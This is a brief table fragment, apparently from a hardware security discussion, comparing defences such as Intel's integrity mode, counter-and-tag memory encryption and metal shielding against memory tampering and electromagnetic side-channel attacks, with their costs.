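| Intel's integrity mode | Redirecting protected addresses | No new hardware on supported processors; measure the loss of speed |
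| Encryption with counters and tags | Reading keys by comparison; altering or restoring data | A new processor design, and memory: 8 bytes for each counter and each tag per 64-byte block would add 25% |
| Metal shielding | Electromagnetic measurement from a distance | Depends on the rack and its cooling |
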